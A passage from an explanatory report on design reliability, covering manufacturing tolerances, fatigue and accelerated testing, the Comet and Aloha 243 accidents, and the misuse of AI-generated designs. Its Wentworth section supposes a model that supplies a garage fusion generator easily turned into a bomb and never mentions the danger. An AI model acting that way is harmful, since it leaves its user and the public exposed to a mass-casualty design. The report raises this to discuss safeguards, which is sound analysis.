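| Milling | Cutter 10 mm wide and 40 mm long, on a head 60 mm wide | The cutter has to reach every surface without the head hitting the part |
| Casting | Sides that taper by at least 3 degrees; material at least 5 mm thick | The part has to slide out of the mould |

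The program produced more than 80 designs in under two hours, and all met a vibration requirement. But the 3D-printed design that Chahid and colleagues examined broke the overhang limit, probably because the regions it had to fill or avoid left too little room. The software applied the limit more as a target, so someone has to check the finished shape against each numerical requirement. The designs were also far from ready to make. Those intended for milling, for example, still needed features for a clamp to hold.

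These limits determine which shapes a process can make. A tolerance is how far the finished part may differ from the drawing, and even a small difference can matter. GE's brief for the bracket allowed walls as thin as 1.27 mm. If a printer makes such a wall 0.1 mm too thin, and the wall bends like a flat plate, it loses 22% of its stiffness and the stress in it rises by 18%. If the calculated stress in that wall were 130.9 ksi, just under GE's limit of 131 ksi, the actual stress would be about 154 ksi.

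### Designing for the worst case

Robust design makes the search allow for such errors. Let *x* be the design, δ one possible variation, Δ the set of variations the engineers have listed, and *f* the performance. The search looks for the design with the best worst case:

$$\max_x\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta} f(x,\delta).$$

In topology optimisation, Δ often contains just the drawn, slightly eroded and slightly dilated versions of each shape. *Topology Optimization for Large-Scale Additive Manufacturing* (2021) credits this method to Ole Sigmund and notes that it has the useful side effect of producing a minimum feature size. If erosion removes 0.2 mm from every surface, a strut 0.3 mm wide disappears and the structure falls apart, so the search avoids struts that thin. Dilation does the same for narrow gaps. Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández (2021), in *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining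 parameters*, found that the search needs all three versions to control the minimum size of both the solid parts and the gaps.

The formula protects only against variations in Δ. In this invented example, two optical devices transmit different shares of the light.

| | As drawn | Eroded | Dilated | Rough edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 98% | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Device B | 94% | 91% | 92% | 70% |

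If Δ contains only the first three columns, robust design picks B, which never drops below 91%. If the factory also leaves rough edges, B's worst case is 70%, and A would have been the safer choice. The robust search applied the formula correctly, but Δ did not include roughness.

The sets of variations tested in practice are incomplete because combinations of variations multiply as quickly as combinations of operating conditions, and each one requires a simulation. *BOSON⁻¹* (2024), a method for designing photonic chips, covers three outcomes of lithography (printing the pattern with light), as well as the etching that follows and changes in temperature. In its model of silicon, 50 degrees of warming raises the refractive index by about a quarter of a percent.

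Manufacturing variations can interact, so checking them one at a time, though less work, can miss failures. *PRISM* (2026) maps how a device's transmission depends jointly on the focus of the lithography and on the light-sensitive coating. Tests of uniform erosion can also miss local errors. In a typical test, *Inverse-designed photonic interfaces beyond eigenmode expansion limits* (2026) simulated 43 nanometres of erosion and dilation, and the extra loss stayed below about 0.25 decibels, or 6% of the light. That is reassuring about errors that affect every edge equally, but *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) warns that a small error in a sensitive spot can dominate performance even when the overall shape is very accurate.

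### What optimised devices lose when made

Photonics has good evidence on manufacturing limits because researchers can make a device and measure its light. *Fabrication-Aware Inverse Design With Shape Optimization For Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2024) reports that optimised devices typically lose more performance in fabrication than traditional ones. In one case, fabrication severely rounded square, trapezoidal or triangular corrugations 10 to 40 nanometres wide, and the measured bandwidths were narrower than the design values. When the optimisation allowed for such effects, the resulting devices each lost up to 0.6 decibels less light. At that maximum, about 15% more light passes through one device, and about four times as much through a chain of ten.

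*Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) tested where such errors matter most by making versions of a device with chosen regions altered. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, altering the most sensitive region caused a loss of 3.65 decibels, or 57% of the light, while altering a control region caused a loss of 7%. The simulation had ranked the regions correctly, but the measured losses were larger than predicted, which the paper attributes partly to rough edges and uneven etching that the simulation omitted. At 1,310 nanometres, a different region was the most sensitive. A factory that protected only the most sensitive region for one wavelength could therefore make devices that fail at the other.

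Designers can work around an incomplete set by measuring the real device during the search. In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a slab whose optical properties they can change by projecting a pattern of light onto it. They spent 43 hours collecting data to train a model of the slab. After that, each new function took 10 to 20 minutes to design, as they measured the real slab's output and used the model to choose the next change. The finished patterns performed about as well as conventional inverse-designed devices. Zhao and colleagues never found the cause of some distortions in the slab, but the method still accounted for them.

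A pattern found this way suits one slab, much as Thompson's evolved circuit suited one piece of silicon. That matters less when someone can project a new pattern in seconds than it does for a bracket, whose shape is fixed at manufacture.

### How materials wear out

Even a perfectly made part degrades in service. Four mechanisms cause many failures in metal parts and electronics, and an automated design search can easily make each one worse.

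| Mechanism | What happens | What speeds it up | How a search can worsen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Repeated loading starts a crack and makes it grow | Higher stress, more cycles, sharp corners | Removing metal that a single load doesn't need |
| Corrosion | The surroundings eat into the metal | Moisture, salt, crevices | Thinning the metal or adding narrow gaps |
| Creep | The part slowly stretches under a steady load | Heat, stress | Removing metal near a hot component |
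| Electromigration | Electric current pushes atoms along a wire until a gap opens | Heat, current density | Narrowing wires to save space |

Fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises. Engineers often approximate it as proportional to 1/*S*ᵐ, where *S* is the stress range and *m* depends on the material and shape. With *m* = 5, removing a sixth of a strut's cross-section raises the stress by 20% and shortens its life by 60%. Most steels have a stress below which they don't fatigue, but aluminium alloys have no clear limit of this kind. A wire's life under electromigration is often inversely proportional to the square of the current density, so a wire half as wide might last a quarter as long.

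Creep usually becomes important in a metal above about 40% of its melting temperature in kelvin, which is roughly 100 °C for pure aluminium. Solder is already above that threshold at room temperature, so limiting the operating domain to room temperature doesn't rule out creep.

Two degradation mechanisms acting together can do more damage than separate tests of each suggest. In corrosion fatigue, corrosion makes pits where cracks start, and each load cycle opens the cracks and exposes fresh metal to corrosion. The damage then depends on time as well as on the number of cycles, which makes it hard to test quickly. An artery flexes a stent about 37 million times a year. A machine running at 50 cycles a second can apply that many cycles in nine days, but a magnesium stent takes most of a year to dissolve. The nine-day test therefore flexes a nearly new stent and misses the months when corrosion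 has thinned the stent and the artery is still flexing it.

### How an accelerated test can miss a failure

Few companies can wait ten years to find out whether a product lasts ten years. For mechanisms driven by heat, engineers run the product hot and convert the test time into time in use with the Arrhenius formula:

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

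*AF* is the acceleration factor. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the mechanism's rate depends on temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Temperatures are in kelvin.

If a circuit will run at 55 °C (328 K) and is tested at 125 °C (398 K), a degradation mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV goes about 78 times as fast in the test as in service, and one with 0.3 eV only about 6.5 times as fast. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents 78,000 hours of service (almost nine years) for the 0.7 eV mechanism, but only 6,500 hours (about nine months) for the 0.3 eV mechanism. If engineers plan the test around 0.7 eV and the product passes, they may promise five years of service when the test covered only about nine months of the 0.3 eV mechanism.

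Running the test until something breaks doesn't solve this.

| Mechanism | Failure at 125 °C | Failure at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 1,000 hours | 78,000 hours (8.9 years) |
| 0.3 eV | 3,000 hours | 19,000 hours (2.2 years) |

In the test, every sample fails from the 0.7 eV mechanism before the other mechanism has time to appear. The engineers predict a life of nearly nine years, but customers see failures after two. Testing at several temperatures lets engineers calculate the activation energy instead of assuming it. If parts last 4,000 hours at 100 °C and 1,000 hours at 125 °C, the formula gives 0.71 eV. But that figure describes whichever mechanism caused failure first at those temperatures, so at least one test needs to run close to the temperature of use, even though it will take much longer.

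Heat does little to speed up damage from vibration, and it can hide corrosion by drying the part out. A specification should therefore name the degradation mechanisms that matter and require a test for each one and for any pair likely to interact. "1,000 hours at 125 °C" is a test condition, and the requirement behind it may never have been written down.

### The Comet's fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, entered service in 1952. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident library, de Havilland tested the aircraft more thoroughly than the rules required. To prove that a prototype fuselage was strong, engineers pressurised it about 30 times, to as much as twice the working pressure. They later used the same fuselage for a fatigue test, where it lasted 16,000 simulated flights, well beyond the planned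 life of 10,000, before cracking at the corner of a squarish window.

Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. One had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the other 900. Between the two accidents, de Havilland modified the fleet to deal with every cause it could imagine, but it didn't consider fatigue of the fuselage. The prototype's fatigue test had been misleading because an earlier strength test had overloaded the structure. The overloads permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in production Comets, which had not been overloaded in this way. In 1956 British regulators began to require a fatigue test on a cabin not previously used for strength tests.

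### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 was levelling off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its roof tore away. The escaping air swept out a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, who died. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people on board, eight of whom had serious injuries. A passenger later said she had seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded.

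The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* traces the failure to the way Boeing joined the fuselage panels on its early 737s. The panels overlapped by about three inches and were held together by glue and three rows of rivets. The glue was supposed to carry the load from cabin pressure. Workers had to keep it on dry ice until shortly before use. It bonded badly if moisture condensed on it or it warmed too soon, and some areas never bonded.

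Moisture got into the gaps and corroded the aluminium, which loosened more of the glue. The load then moved to the rivets. Boeing had cut the recesses for the rivet heads through the full thickness of the outer sheet, leaving a knife edge where stress concentrated. Cracks started at many neighbouring rivets and eventually joined up, which engineers call multiple site damage. Japan's Failure Knowledge Database lists corrosion fatigue as its cause on this aircraft.

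Boeing thought the fuselage was safe partly because it had pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for, without major cracks. The aircraft that failed had made 89,680 flights. But the test section probably had good glue, and it was tested in a dry laboratory, so the test didn't reproduce the aircraft's 19 years in salt air.

The other reason was a safeguard. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and open a flap of skin, letting the air out harmlessly. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped as planned. But a row of small cracks can suddenly link up into one that is already longer than 40 inches. Boeing had also glued the straps on, and airlines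 had reported loose ones since 1974. Bad glue could therefore both start the cracks and disable the safeguard against them, which would make this a common-cause failure.

Aloha scheduled major inspections by flight hours, but fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, because each one pressurises the cabin once. Aloha's interval was 15,000 flight hours, shorter than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But its flights were so short that it made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed, so its aircraft made one and a half times the intended number of flights between inspections. Aloha also split each major inspection into 52 packages, so nobody looked at the whole aircraft at once.

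### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer thinks accidents like this can't always be prevented. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) defines an **epistemic accident** as one that happens because a technical assumption proves false, although people had good reasons to hold it at the time. Engineers have to choose which variables to include in a test using the same theories that the test is meant to check. Boeing's engineers believed that cracks grew slowly and that flying engine blades would cause the worst ruptures, so they tested with blades.

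Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents, in which small faults combine by chance in a way that is unlikely to happen again. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone finds the cause, as with the Comet, because the false assumption behind it applies to every copy of the design. Engineers also learn something new about the world from an epistemic accident. Such accidents are more likely in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience with them.

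The official investigators saw Aloha differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported two decades before Downer's paper, so it was not answering him, but its findings are the best evidence against his reading. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) concludes that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage. It and the FAA's account describe a long series of warnings:

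| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Airlines first report corrosion in the joints |
| 1972 | Boeing stops making this type of joint and tells airlines how to inspect for corrosion |
| 1974 | Boeing adds an inspection for fatigue cracks, before anyone has found one in service |
| 1984 | Aloha reports the first such crack |
| August 1987 | Boeing issues an alert calling for inspection of all the lap joints |
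| October 1987 | Boeing's own continued fatigue testing produces multiple site cracks |
| November 1987 | Boeing tells Aloha that its most-flown 737s are in poor structural condition |

Aloha had also found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint that later failed. The FAA required inspections in 1987, but only of one pair of joints, and the roof failed at a different one. An FAA employee testified that the agency had based this choice on which joints were most likely to crack and how much work a wider order would involve.

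Downer would reply that warnings stand out only in hindsight, because engineers see many small defects that never cause a failure. At the time, the board voted 4 to 1 to put the main blame on Aloha's maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). The dissenter, Joseph Nall, thought the whole industry had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft. Aloha's president said the cracks had not been detectable, although an NTSB metallurgist had found missed cracks in a piece of skin that mechanics had already repaired.

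The hindsight argument is weak here, because Boeing had singled out these joints in writing eight months before the accident, and following its advice required no new theory of metal fatigue. Downer has a stronger case about the accident's severity. Tests and experience supported the belief that a crack would open a small flap, and that belief led regulators to leave the skin out of an extra inspection programme. However, the loose straps and the October 1987 test had given people some reason to doubt it. The Aloha accident looks preventable, and an honest mistake about tear straps seems to have made it far worse.

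The Comet is a better example of an epistemic accident. De Havilland had exceeded the requirements, the test result seemed to leave a wide margin, and nobody had experience with pressurised jets. Downer doesn't apply the idea to every failure. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the panel blowout on a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 to a simple, preventable error.

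If Downer is right about innovation, unusual machine-designed parts carry a risk that more computing won't remove. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium behaves. An optimiser can propose 80 new frames in two hours, but none has a service record. A company could limit the risk by introducing one novelty at a time, such as a new shape in a familiar alloy, and by putting a few parts into service well ahead of the rest.

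### Damage tolerance

Designers have dealt with fatigue in three main ways. The Comet had a "safe life", a number of flights after which major parts would need repair or replacement. Boeing and others preferred "fail-safe" structures, with spare load paths and features that stop cracks. The modern standard, "damage tolerance", combines the two. Designers assume that the structure already contains cracks and check whether inspectors will find them before they become dangerous.

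Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack in an aircraft's skin once it is 2 mm long, the skin fails when the crack reaches 64 mm, and the crack doubles in length every 3,000 flights. Growing from 2 to 64 mm takes five doublings, or 15,000 flights, so an inspection every 5,000 flights gives three chances to find the crack. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, and the misses are independent, one crack in 1,000 gets past all three.

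The Aloha accident shows how both assumptions can fail. When cracks grow from every rivet in a row, they may link up while each is still short. If they link up at 8 mm, a crack is detectable for only two doublings, or 6,000 flights, which guarantees just one inspection. Misses also aren't independent when the same inspectors repeat the checks with the same gaps in their training. One of Aloha's inspectors couldn't explain what signs of corrosion to look for.

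US rules had included damage tolerance since 1978, and a separate programme was meant to extend it to older aircraft. But the 737's thin skin was exempt, because a crack there was expected to open a flap and so be easily noticed. After the accident, the FAA required manufacturers of new designs to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking won't occur within the aircraft's planned life. It also required airlines to run corrosion programmes. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and in 2009 fatigue opened a hole in the fuselage of another 737, which landed without serious injuries.

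An automated search can include damage tolerance by adding cracks to the set Δ. The evaluator would simulate each candidate with single cracks and rows of cracks at every likely site, and reject designs that couldn't carry the load until the next inspection. This would make the search less likely to remove every spare load path. The specification would also have to require that inspectors can reach each site, since the curved, branching shapes that optimisers tend to produce can hide surfaces from view. Nobody can take out a stent to inspect it, so its design has to survive undetected damage for as long as the artery needs support.

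### Durability tests of AI-designed parts

The 2025 and 2026 studies of AI-designed parts provide little evidence on how long such parts last. Starostina and colleagues judged their stents by simulation, and the researchers who tested AI agents on brackets and photonic chips also judged the designs that way. Chahid and colleagues didn't build their satellite frame. The researchers who did make photonic devices mostly measured how well the devices worked when new.

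*Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (2026) used an AI-guided search to choose experiments on GRCop-42, a copper alloy for rocket engines. With few experiments, it found settings that print the alloy at laser powers of 500 to 1,000 watts, which nobody had done before. The search was for settings that print successfully, but an alloy that prints well can still crack after repeated heating and cooling.

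Manufacturers may have durability results they haven't published, particularly for aircraft and medical parts. The missing tests for simple fatigue wouldn't take long. A machine running at 50 cycles a second could load a printed bracket ten million times in under three days, and testing a dozen copies would begin to show how much fatigue life varies. Corrosion and creep tests would take months or years, even though an AI agent can now produce the design in an afternoon.

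## Misuse and dangers the user does not ask about

Neither GE's brief for the jet-engine bracket nor the stent's specification contains misuse cases. This omission does little harm for a stent, which has few other uses. It could matter a great deal for a design that releases a lot of energy or is easy to copy, because somebody could use such a design to hurt people even if it meets every requirement and lasts for decades.

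### The fusion generator

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). A user asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, for a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the user posts the plans online, giving everyone access to cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a thermonuclear bomb. The user could have learned this by asking GPT-N but never thought to, and other people eventually work it out for themselves.

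Wentworth argues from this story that restricting an AI to actions people can undo isn't enough, because nobody can take back published information. He also argues that people often don't know what to ask about a system too complicated for them to understand, although AI help is most valuable for such systems. He concludes that a tool is unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. The dangers of a table saw are obvious, so leaving safety to the operator usually works, though some saws now stop when they touch skin.

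The claim about published information is true, but it doesn't make the harm unavoidable. A commenter on the post pointed out that a bomb-maker also needs materials and has to hide the work. A truck driver once reconstructed the design of an early atomic bomb from public sources, but without a uranium core he could build only a replica. Governments can keep controlling a scarce material long after a design is public. Wentworth's scenario mostly excludes such control because anyone with a garage could build the generator. The irreversibility of publication therefore matters most for designs that need only ordinary parts.

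### Replies to Wentworth

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe. He gave the example of a knife, which isn't safe for a baby, though nobody concludes much about knives from that. He wanted an argument that the harm was likely and severe enough to justify working on it.

Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by mistake, until someone put a little rubber wheel on the gear lever. He argued that a designer who deals with a danger gambles once, instead of making users gamble every time.

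Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose designers and users each overlook a certain danger one time in 1,000, and 1,000 people use the tool independently. If safety is left to them, the chance that at least one overlooks the danger is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the designer is responsible, the chance of any unsafe use is 0.1%. The expected number of unsafe uses is one whether the designer or each user is responsible, because a designer's mistake affects all 1,000 people. The two arrangements are therefore about equally good when the injuries would be minor. Making the designer responsible is much better when one accident would be nearly as bad as a thousand.

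Shah thought that accident rates had probably been falling for centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them. If the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents stays small however long people use the technology. Suppose the expected number of disasters is 0.1 in the first year and halves every year after that. The total over all time is

$$0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2,$$

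compared with ten per century at a constant rate. That is reassuring if people can recover from a disaster and learn from it, as aircraft makers did after the Comet. If they can't recover, it means about an 18% chance of an irreversible loss, with half of the expected total in the first year, before anyone has learned much. Wentworth's conclusion therefore seems too strong for most tools and about right for the few designs where one mistake is enough.

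Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth whether GPT-N mattered to the story, since a human inventor could spend years on the same generator and make the same mistake. Byrnes suggested ordinary remedies, such as compulsory training for inventors, structured interviews and red teams (people who look for ways to cause harm with a design). These can't catch everything, but AI systems will overlook things too. Wentworth largely agreed that GPT-N was incidental. His concern was that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to design complex machines.

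Byrnes's remedies would probably have worked in the scenario as written. "Can someone turn this into a weapon?" would be near the top of any inventor's checklist, and a provider could have the AI answer it for every energy device. The fusion generator is therefore a poor example of Wentworth's claim about unasked questions. The claim does hold in the harder case, where no stock question covers the danger and reviewers can't follow the design.

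The commenter Noosphere89 argued that the case is misuse, not misalignment, because the AI did what its user wanted and other people built the bombs. On this view, the remedies are to keep such models closed and control what users can do with them. Responding earlier to a similar proposal, Wentworth agreed that restricting access was necessary but said that a small group of well-meaning users could still ask for a generator, forget to ask about bombs and publish the plans.

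The story involves both misuse and a requirement gap. The bomb-maker misuses the design, while the user who publishes it would never have wanted a design that makes bombs easy to build but didn't mention this in the request. Controls on bomb-makers don't close that gap. A better specification could, but it wouldn't stop a user who wants a bomb.

### What engineers and companies have to foresee

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, limits what a designer must foresee to **reasonably foreseeable misuse**, which is use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The standard's examples include losing concentration, reacting by reflex when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to finish a job, and acting under pressure to keep a machine running. EU machinery law uses almost the same definition.

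The EU AI Act adapts the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to software, defining it as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to estimate the risks of both intended use and such misuse, but only where they can reasonably reduce those risks through the system's design or by providing technical information.

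Article 9 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 9, for AI used in listed fields such as hiring, education and policing | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
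| Article 9, for AI safety components in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| Comparable rules for AI in machinery, under machinery law | Due by 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |

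Even in 2028, Article 9 probably won't cover most AI design assistants, because designing a generator is not one of the listed uses and the assistant is not a component of the generator. Product law covers the generator itself once somebody sells it. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, also treat digital manufacturing files as products. Those rules mostly wouldn't cover a hobbyist who posts free plans, like Wentworth's user.

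The ban on abusive images already imposes a duty to guard against misuse. It covers systems intended to make such images, and systems built for other purposes that produce them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. A company can market the second kind only with reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

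This goes further than the usual machinery rule, which mostly covers careless or hurried people, because it requires companies to plan for deliberate abuse. It is also much easier to comply with than a general duty to foresee abuse, since legislators had already named the harm. The duty to correct reported misuse requires no foresight, but correction comes too late once a bomb design has been published.

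### Intended use, misuse and abuse of a nail gun

A nail gun drives nails with compressed air. It has a spring-loaded tip that the worker must press against a surface before the gun will fire.

| Kind of use | What the person does | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Presses the tip against a board and pulls the trigger | Provide enough force and limit the recoil |
| Foreseeable misuse | Carries the gun with a finger on the trigger and bumps the tip against a leg | Make the gun fire only if the worker presses the tip first and then pulls the trigger, for every nail |
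| Foreseeable misuse | Tapes the tip back to work faster | Stop the gun from firing again until the tip has sprung out |
| Deliberate abuse | Disables the tip and fires at somebody | Make the tip harder to disable |

An optimiser set only to maximise nails per minute would probably produce a trigger that the worker can hold down while bouncing the tip along the board. Some real nail guns have such triggers because they are fast. These guns also fire if someone carries them with the trigger held and the tip bumps a leg. The specification would have to prohibit firing in that situation, because the worker described in the intended-use row never encounters it.

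Someone who tapes back a nail gun's tip to save time makes the same change to the gun as someone who does it to hurt somebody. A lock that resists tape helps against both, and the designer doesn't need to know their motives. But a determined attacker has time and tools, so the lock can only delay the abuse, and the criminal law has to deal with the rest. What counts as foreseeable misuse can also change, since a manufacturer that has received reports of taped tips can hardly call the practice unforeseeable.

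In the same exercise for the fusion generator, heating a house would be the intended use, and running the generator after its shielding has worn out would be foreseeable misuse. Using the design to build a bomb would be deliberate abuse, so an engineer who followed the machinery standard carefully might have improved the shielding and still published the plans.

### Why a list of known hazards misses new ones

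A provider could refuse to supply designs that resemble known weapons. If *s*(*x*, *h*) measures how similar a design *x* is to a listed hazard *h*, the filter blocks *x* when

$$\max_h s(x,h) \ge \tau,$$

where τ is the threshold. The trouble is that resemblance is usually a matter of form, and danger depends on what the design can do. Wentworth's generator would look most like other generators. Automated search makes this worse, because people use it precisely to find unfamiliar designs that do a familiar job. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found in 2025 that software for screening DNA-synthesis orders could miss hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned.

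Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous designs but also blocks more harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it produces about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous request. A test of what a design can do, like the one Ammann proposed for viruses, does not depend on the design's form, but it works only for harms that somebody has thought to test for.

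### Volunteering dangers, review and restricted release

The most direct remedy for the fusion scenario is to have the AI report dangers without being asked. This gives the user information the AI already has, whereas a clarifying question asks the user for a missing requirement. GPT-N had the information about the bomb, so an instruction to report serious dangers with every design would have been enough.

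It wouldn't help if the AI didn't recognise the danger. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that this is likely for a model that only imitates human writing. If 99% of the people who invented such a generator saw the danger and kept quiet, all the published articles would come from the 1% who missed it, and a model that imitated those articles would miss it too. Developers now train models to do much more than imitate, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2020, but a model may still have learned less about dangers that careful people have kept to themselves.

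A warning can also help a malicious user, since knowing that a design could be turned into a bomb is as useful to a terrorist as to a careful inventor. For the worst dangers, it may be better for the AI to withhold the design and alert the provider's safety staff. Another commenter suggested that the AI keep talking to the user until it is clear that the user understands and approves of the consequences for society. That would protect a well-meaning user from a mistake, but one user can't consent on behalf of everyone a bomb could harm.

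Review before publication brings in people who know things that the user and the AI may not. A weapons expert might recognise the generator's danger immediately. But reviewers can't catch a danger that none of them understands, or one in a design that nobody submits. Software also produces designs much faster than people can review them.

Review works less well when many groups hold the same design. Suppose ten teams each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

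$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The teams can reduce it by agreeing to publish only if most of them approve, but the agreement doesn't bind a team nobody knows about.

Restricted release means giving the plans only to vetted manufacturers, or selling the device without the plans. Publication can't be undone, so the main advantage of restricting release is that the provider can still decide to publish later. It also allows more time for someone to ask about a danger the first user missed, but someone still has to think of it, and the vetted manufacturers may overlook it just as easily. The restriction can also fail if the plans leak or a buyer takes the device apart to learn how it works. If another company's model can design the same generator, the restriction works only until someone asks that model to do so.

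Restriction has a drawback even when it works, because nobody gets cheap power from a safe generator that stays secret. A provider therefore needs a reason to delay one design rather than another. Large energy release, ordinary materials and easy copying are reasonable grounds, and a reviewer can check for all of them without knowing exactly how someone might misuse the design.

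## Estimating the risk from failures not yet seen

Testing can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, which a design reviewer cannot check for. The record of many tests also gives some idea of how often more of these dangers will appear. Statisticians can estimate that rate from the record, but only under conditions that machine-designed systems often fail to meet.

### Known and unknown scenarios

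ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on harm without a malfunction, deals with what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
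| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A delivery robot blocking a kerb ramp, for example, belongs in area 3 until somebody imagines it or sees it happen. Once engineers list it, it moves to area 2 and they can write a test for it. If they change the robot and it passes the test, the scenario moves to area 1, though a later software update could move it back. Engineers explore area 3 with random simulation and long drives on real roads.

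The standard aims to make encountering an area 3 scenario sufficiently unlikely. It suggests 16 methods for judging this but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

Engineers can't estimate the remaining risk just by counting the scenarios they have moved out of area 3. If one car has ten unknown hazards that each occur once in a million miles, and another has 10,000 that each occur once in a billion miles, both have the same total risk, one hazard per 100,000 miles. Finding and fixing ten hazards would remove all of this risk from the first car but only 0.1% of it from the second. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if real hazards are like the second car's, finding enough of them may cost more than any company can afford.

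### The rule of three

A simple calculation limits the total risk without a list of hazards. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent and typical of real use. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

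For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. The limit covers failures from unknown causes too, as long as somebody would recognise them as failures.

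Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 34 years. A system that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. A system three times as reliable as required has a 63% chance of at least one failure during the test, and one ten times as reliable has a 26% chance.

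### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method overcomes this problem. Their example was software allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure.

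Some engineers hoped to estimate a program's failure rate by extrapolating from debugging, since a program usually fails less often after each repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on only 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of these bugs appeared.

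Others hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But testing can't establish that independence. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably not show it. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicted.

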